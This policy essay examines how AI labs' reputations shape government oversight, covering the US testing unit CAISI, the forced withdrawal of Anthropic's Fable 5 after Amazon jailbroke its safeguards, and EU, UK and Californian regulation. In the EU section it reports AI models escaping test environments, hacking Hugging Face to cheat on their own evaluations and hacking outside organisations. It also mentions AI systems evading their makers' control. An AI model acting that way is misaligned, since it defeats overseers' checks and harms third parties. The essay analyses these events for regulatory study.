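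Most of this criticism would also apply to other labs. OpenAI has a public goal of automating AI research, and its safety framework also lets it respond to competitors' releases. Anthropic draws more anger partly because it has been the most vocal in claiming to be careful. Critics can fairly accuse it of hypocrisy, but regulators should judge how dangerous a lab's conduct is, whatever the lab says about itself. If regulators punished only labs that had made promises, other labs would learn not to make any.

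The signatures measure opinion only among people who chose to sign. Nobody knows how many others saw the statement and declined, and some signatories may have known only what they had read in the press. But the variety of signatories suggests that Anthropic's reputation has suffered with several audiences.

### Which evidence a regulator could use

Polls and petitions show how people see the AI labs. Legislators can learn from them that voters want binding rules, and a lab can learn that it is losing the scientists it hopes to hire. But they don't justify inspecting one lab less than another.

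The facts behind a scorecard's grades are more useful than the grades. An overall C+ combines dozens of judgements, but a regulator can quickly verify that a safety report is missing or that a lab missed a deadline. Safety frameworks are also valuable, because a law can require a firm to follow what it has written. Outside reviews are the most reliable of these measures when the reviewer sees unpublished records, chooses what to examine and can publish the findings. The lab should not be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes the result.

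A regulator could also test the scorecards by asking the 16 firms that signed the White House promises for confidential evidence of how they protect their model weights, then comparing the answers with the scores that Wang and colleagues gave them. If the 11 firms that scored zero were as secure as the rest, the scores would have measured only how much each firm published. If their security was clearly worse, disclosure would be a useful sign of care, and the regulator could begin its inspections with the firms that publish least.

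## US federal oversight of AI, 2023 to 2026

The American unit best placed to ask labs for such evidence has never had the power to demand it. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a small team within NIST that would test frontier models and write guidance on testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the unit test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading labs agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

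The unit began with no track record and no legal authority over the labs, though it could benefit from some of NIST's good reputation. If the claim about agencies is right, the unit should have gained power as people came to respect its work.

### Respect without power

The people who dealt with the unit seem to have respected it. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which the Republican senator sent to two White House officials, calls the unit's experts a "trusted resource" for the top American AI developers. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. OpenAI presumably thinks the unit is competent, though it may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with legal powers.

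The unit earned some of this respect by publishing its findings. Budd particularly praised its reports on security weaknesses in Chinese models and its comparisons of their abilities with those of American models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an anonymous online tracker, puts the number of published evaluations above 40. That count may include unpublished tests, since the unit also examined models that labs had not yet released.

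The unit has a good technical reputation but little funding. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the leading American labs are far larger than the British ones.

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes as a shift from "safety" to "innovation". The latest name, CAISSI, reflects the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Dropping "safety" probably weakened the unit's moral reputation with people who wanted it to protect the public. But it may have saved the unit, since Trump had revoked the Biden order on AI that led to the unit's creation. The unit's competence and its usefulness in the rivalry with China may also have helped it survive.

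### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was meanwhile losing the administration's goodwill. The company had insisted on some limits to how the armed forces could use Claude, its main model, while the Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful use of a product. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes a feud that had lasted almost a year by June 2026.

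Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which marks a supplier as a danger to military systems. A Reuters report in Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), dates the label to March, while Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates it to February, perhaps because the announcement came before the formal notice. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fought over the label in federal court. The day after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

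This case fits poorly with the claim that careful firms get lighter treatment. Anthropic asked for more caution than the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon punished it. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a supplier would cooperate than whether it was careful. Anthropic's refusal probably improved its moral reputation among people who fear military AI.

### A director who lasted days

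Anthropic's poor standing seems to have also affected the testing unit. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, and replaced him within days. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the Washington Post reported that officials pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic. A department official gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

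If the Post's sources are right, the unit lost an expert director because the administration disliked one lab. This also harmed the unit's procedural reputation, because outsiders could conclude that its head needs political approval. Keeping a former Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models is defensible, but the same argument applies to OpenAI, where Burns had also worked, and the reports mention only his ties to Anthropic.

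His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July without giving a public reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. With each departure, the unit probably also lost some of the familiarity with firms that matters in Carpenter's model.

### The June order and the end of publication

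In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to sound out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Wiles helped reopen contact with the company. Werner found that members of Congress were more willing to meet admired firms, but Anthropic got its meetings because people were afraid of its product.

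Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed signing a similar order, fearing that it would dull America's technological edge, PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. An earlier draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to Gizmodo. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a shorter process:

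1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
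4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licensing system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as better cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

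The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST's director only as one of the officials the security agencies must consult. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to The Standing's summary, the halt was to last until the government had put the order into effect. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

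The government had a plausible reason to withhold some results, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose which model to steal or misuse. But the halt was much broader than that reason would justify. A testing unit that publishes nothing loses moral reputation with the public, and it can't improve its technical reputation with outside scientists because they can't judge work they haven't seen.

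CAISI's admirers protested. Senator Ted Budd's office announced his letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Congress asked more questions in August. CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and CNBC noticed that CAISI was not among the agencies named, as Сизов recounts.

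Bertelli and Busuioc worry that an admired agency can rally its supporters against elected politicians. Labs and some legislators thought well of this unit, but it could not do this because the White House controlled its leadership and publications. The claim may still hold for bodies with a statute or a large public following, as the Post Office and the FDA had.

### Nineteen days without Fable

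On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later the government forced the company to withdraw both. Anthropic and the government give different accounts of nearly every step.

The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

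Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and on 11 June the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that the models could be jailbroken. At 5:21pm the next day Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

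Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique at issue amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

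This evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but it has some outside support. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS News that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

One official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first denied that the problem was real. A source close to Anthropic disputed this. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The White House said it had no choice and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

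Yet the officials' comments suggest that Anthropic's reputation mattered. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one said, adding that some colleagues had wanted to give it a chance and now felt let down. A source said the solution might be an "attitude fix". None of this proves that reputation decided the outcome, because officials could be annoyed with Anthropic and still act for security reasons.

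A rough calculation shows how much an official's existing opinion of a lab could matter. Suppose testers find a narrow jailbreak soon after release in 80% of careful labs' models and 95% of careless ones'. By Bayes' rule, Amazon's report should then have lowered an official's belief that Anthropic was careful only slightly, from 0.90 to about 0.88 or from 0.50 to about 0.46. If the official thought a lab safe enough only above 0.80, the earlier opinion would have decided the matter in both cases.

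The percentages are invented. A more capable model does more harm if its safeguards fail, and an official could reasonably have been stricter with Fable than with GPT-5.5 for that reason alone. Still, Anthropic is right that hardly any frontier model could stay on sale if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw one.

### How Anthropic got its models back

In a letter on 26 June, seen by Bloomberg and quoted in Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

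Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also had to agree to look for security risks itself, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

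Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with the testers and computing power for their research. The government's testers need the help, but accepting it would make them partly dependent on a firm whose products they judge. This would not necessarily make them lenient, but it would give critics a reason to doubt a favourable finding.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If they held that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the government acted against the judgement of its own specialists, but they may have formed it only afterwards. CAISI could have settled the question by publishing its evaluation, but the halt was in force, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of the tests of its own safeguards.

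### OpenAI's turn

The government also delayed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials its plans before the launch and, at their request, released the model first to a small group of partners on 26 June. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered export controls | Asked for a limited launch |
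| When it stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | Partners whose names OpenAI had given the government |
| How long it lasted | 19 days | 12 days |

Two rival labs released powerful models in the same month and one got a milder response, which is close to the comparison needed to test whether a lab's reputation affects its oversight. The milder treatment may reflect OpenAI's better standing. But OpenAI also had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's experience, and limiting a launch in advance is much easier than recalling a product. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI did take note, but this is an inference about motives, though a reasonable one.

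OpenAI's better standing did not keep the government from getting involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". The company did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm that thinks the restrictions could help Chinese competitors. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites Politico's finding that people in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation. A firm that has lost the government's favour has reason to want written rules, and other firms may want them too once they see how quickly favour can change.

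### A licensing system nobody enacted

Analysts who agree on little else described the result as licensing. Before the export controls, a writer for Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress. A post on *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, argued that the voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary approval regime. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, saw the Anthropic ban as a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

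The legal basis for the ban was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering all foreigners, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented. The government never published the letter, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

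The Cato Institute, which opposes approval regulation, considers this arrangement worse in some ways than an FDA for AI. A formal agency must at least give technical reasons, publish them and let firms appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that it says it received only orally. Cato fears that any administration could use such a system to punish companies it dislikes.

The FDA's record only partly supports Cato's argument. Formal rules did not stop the agency from authorising hydroxychloroquine in 2020. But the FDA had to publish its standard, so scientists could see the mistake, and it revoked the authorisation within three months.

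The Center for American Progress also fears favouritism. Officials who secretly choose "trusted partners" could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. The Center reports no case of this, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

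If the critics are right about the president's motives, this case differs from those that Carpenter's theory explains best. The FDA gained discretion because several audiences trusted it, whereas the White House gained control over AI releases through an old export law and fear of an AI model. Most Americans had little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI at the time.

### The unpublished framework

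On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order required. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document or said how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News found on 10 September that the document was still not public.

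Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, explained in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders in October did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters to UK AISI because Washington wants to test new models first. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

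The classified tests may need to stay secret, but there is little reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the procedure for appeals. Keeping them secret damages the government's procedural reputation, because a lab can't tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals. It also makes a lab's reputation with officials matter more, because a disliked company can't point to a published rule and show that it complied.

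In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. In the nuclear industry, the self-policing body INPO worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant.

### Closer to the White House

Two former officials who did not want to be named told the Associated Press that officials at the testing unit were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

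Critics told the Associated Press that the unit might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the public needed nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the unit prominence and perhaps more money.

The June order did not mention the unit, and on $10 million a year it can hardly have much influence from a minor position in the Commerce Department. If officials consult it before deciding whether to withdraw a model, its technical judgement may count for more than it did when it published reports. By November, though, the unit still had no permanent head and could not publish.

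The unit would lose its independence, which matters most when its findings are inconvenient. If it concluded that a model the White House wants to release is dangerous, or that a disliked lab's model is safe, publishing that finding would help its reputation for honesty, even with people who disagreed. If it reported only to the White House, nobody else would know that it had given unwelcome advice. A sensible compromise would be to let the unit advise the White House in private and require it to publish a summary of each evaluation after a fixed delay.

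### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, has investigated the labs using powers that the testing unit lacks. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

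The FTC did not need a new law or a reputation for understanding AI to do this. A lab can refuse to let CAISSI test a model, but it cannot simply ignore an FTC subpoena. The FTC has much less experience testing frontier models than CAISSI does, so it will probably be better at comparing a lab's promises with its records than at judging whether a model is dangerous.

Under deception law, the safety claims that earn a company trust can also expose it to legal action. If a company tells customers that it monitors its models closely and its records show otherwise, that claim could become the basis of a case. Some labs might respond by checking their claims more carefully, and others by promising less.

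The FTC had published no conclusions by early December, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC is also less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss its commissioners. Some people will suspect a political motive because Anthropic has poor relations with the White House, but the FTC has also pursued OpenAI, which weakens that suspicion.

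### Rules proposed by the labs

The labs have responded to all this by proposing rules of their own. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so that companies and governments could agree on when to act. The proposal has four measures:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
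- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic benefits from this standard, since it would have won the dispute it just lost if the standard had applied, but the standard is reasonable and any government tester could apply it independently.

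Under the firm claim, well-regarded firms get to help write the rules. Anthropic helped write them while officials were calling it a bad actor. By its own account, it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the June order. Its expertise seems to have mattered more than its reputation, since the government needed people who understood the models and Anthropic had built the one that caused the alarm.

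In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Sizov remarks that CAISI already existed for much the same purpose. A new body would also have to build a reputation from scratch.

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

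Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the words that actually come next. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for three successive words, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. A better model assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and an outside tester could repeat the measurement on text that the lab had never seen.

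Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also thought a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which could make a model far better at hacking, for example, while barely changing its score for predicting text.

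The exchange shows that the two companies can discuss a limit openly and share data, which earlier promises seldom involved. But neither has bound itself to a limit. The model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also suggests a self-interested motive, since an industry that offers to restrain itself may weaken the demand for a law. The companies' sincerity would be easier to judge if they let an outside body measure their unreleased models and publish the results. CAISI could measure them, but it would first need permission to publish.

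## Rules and testing in the EU, the UK, California and New York

The US Commerce Department's testing unit examines models only if the labs consent, and it needs the White House's consent to publish. The EU, the UK, California and New York have made different choices about how much to rely on the labs and what should happen when a lab fails to do what they relied on it to do.

### What the EU offered firms that sign

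The EU's AI Act puts duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as publishing a summary of its training data. The few developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice explains how to do this. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including the developers. Labs, campaigners and academics all helped to shape the rules, and none of them needed a good reputation to take part.

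Signing is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 explaining how it would treat firms that signed and those that did not.

| | Firm that signs | Firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it obeys the act | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code |
| Attention from the AI Office | Checks that it keeps to the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
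| Fines | The Commission may reduce them for commitments the firm has carried out | No such reduction |

The Commission reasoned that signatories would be open about their safety measures and would therefore "benefit from increased trust". It expected to ask other firms more questions because it would know less about them. Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts the same behaviour, because its regulator takes longer with unfamiliar firms even when it has no reason to think they are careless.

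Signing does not create a legal presumption that the firm complies, which only formal technical standards can do, and a firm that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for that chapter. The AI Office also undertook to keep checking the firms it trusted, which avoids the worst feature of Performance Track, the American environmental programme that promised its members fewer routine inspections.

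### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral as signatories, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

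Whether a lab signed the EU's code of practice is weak evidence of how careful it is. xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta refused, but both got the same poor grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. The labs with the best grades all signed, so the list of signatories doesn't help a regulator distinguish between them either.

According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Signing has advantages, so companies are under some pressure to do it. But the act applies equally to firms that refuse, and Meta mainly risked more paperwork and closer questioning by refusing.

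### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed much of it. The rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of an already regulated product. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

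The frontier labs got no such delay, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. National governments are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission their point of contact for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### The AI Office's first requests

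The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that would use these powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation.

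Until August, the EU AI Office's approach had been "very cooperative", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

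In September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests of their own. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating both labs because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, three of them in Anthropic's case. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

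Both labs had signed the code, but the extra trust it promised did not protect them once something had gone wrong. The office started with cooperation and moved to legal demands when cooperation produced too little, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. However, the incidents were so widely reported that almost any regulator would have had to react. A better test of the policy would compare the number of questions the office has sent Meta with the number it has sent a signatory with similar models and no public incident.

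It is less clear how the office punishes a broken obligation. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that information requests alone could not enforce the act. If signatories can skip a mandatory report without penalty, the office will repeat the mistake of OSHA, which let workplaces keep their trusted status after fatal accidents.

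### Does the act reach a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office has power over incidents like these. The act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they escaped. The Commission says that a developer's duties cover a model from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a firm places something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

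The code may help the office here. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether the labs are keeping the promises they made in it, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and reporting cyber incidents. Firms that signed would then face questions about their internal tests that a non-signatory like Meta might avoid, even though the scheme is meant to reward signing. It is also uncertain whether the Commission could fine a lab for breaking a voluntary promise about conduct that the act did not cover.

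### Expertise or procedure

EU regulators have traditionally justified themselves by their expertise. *The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state* (Busuioc and Rimkutė, 2019) quotes the Commission's view that the independence of its agencies' scientific assessments is "their real raison d'être". Procedure matters too, but mainly to protect the experts from interference. Many EU agencies cannot force anyone to follow their opinions, so they need national authorities and firms to respect them.

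Unlike these agencies, the AI Office has legal powers of compulsion, so it depends less on respect. It is also part of the Commission, under a politician, Henna Virkkunen, so it cannot claim to be outside politics as a separate scientific agency can.

The office has tried to make up for this with a scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the incident had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser.

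Even so, most of what the public has seen the office do is procedural, such as sending formal requests and opening channels for complaints and whistleblowers. This is a sensible way for a small unit to start, because it can show that a lab was wrong to ignore a lawful request without having to win a scientific argument. But procedure will not show whether a model is dangerous, and the office's technical reputation will probably depend on the first decision that rests on its own tests.

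Busuioc and Rimkutė also describe how a regulator that relies on expertise can be damaged when another expert body contradicts it. The World Health Organisation's cancer agency had no power over EFSA, but when it contradicted EFSA about glyphosate, the European Parliament opened an investigation and campaigners accused EFSA of undue influence. This happened even though national regulators later agreed with EFSA. A respected testing body such as UK AISI or METR could damage the AI Office in the same way by finding a serious fault in a model that the office had accepted.

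### How UK AISI got into the labs

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 without the power to compel cooperation. At a summit that November, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute access before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they were released.

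The institute made itself useful to the labs partly by hiring people they already respected, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. In 2024 it publicly released Inspect, its software for testing models, so outsiders could judge its methods without seeing any lab's secrets. It was also discreet, using colour names for the five models in its first published results, and it refused to declare any model safe.

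These choices probably helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the American unit got access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same year on a much smaller budget. Labs also had their own reasons to agree. They got free testing from people with access to government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and cooperation made a law look less urgent. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then delayed them, which fits the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett in which voluntary good conduct heads off regulation.

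Readers cannot use results about a model identified only by a colour to decide which lab to trust. The institute has since become more open, and its report of a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 named the model.

### The American request

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An administration official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

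Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

UK AISI still had a good reputation with the labs. Bloomberg still called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and its tests had recently found something important. Access failed because the labs had to care more about the US government's goodwill than Britain's. Anthropic had particular reason to, since the US government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. An agency that relies on its reputation therefore needs firms to be free to act on their good opinion of it.

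The request asks for American testing first, so it may only delay British testing. But finding a fault is most valuable before release, when the lab can still fix it. If American reviews take 30 days and the lab launches as soon as they end, the institute can't test before release.

A legal right of access would strengthen Britain's position, but it would work best for models that labs want to sell in Britain, which will eventually be most of them. Even the EU's powers are clearest for models on the European market, and a model that only American organisations can use may never reach that market.

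### California's two attempts

California is home to most of the leading American labs, and in 2024 its legislature tried to regulate them more directly. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly independent audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

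OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter. Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked the drafters to drop a proposed new state agency and to punish developers for actual harm instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. It suggested that courts could consider the quality of a firm's safety plan when deciding whether the firm had been careful enough.

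The drafters accepted much of this. They removed the agency, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with the looser duty to take reasonable care, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when a small model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security.

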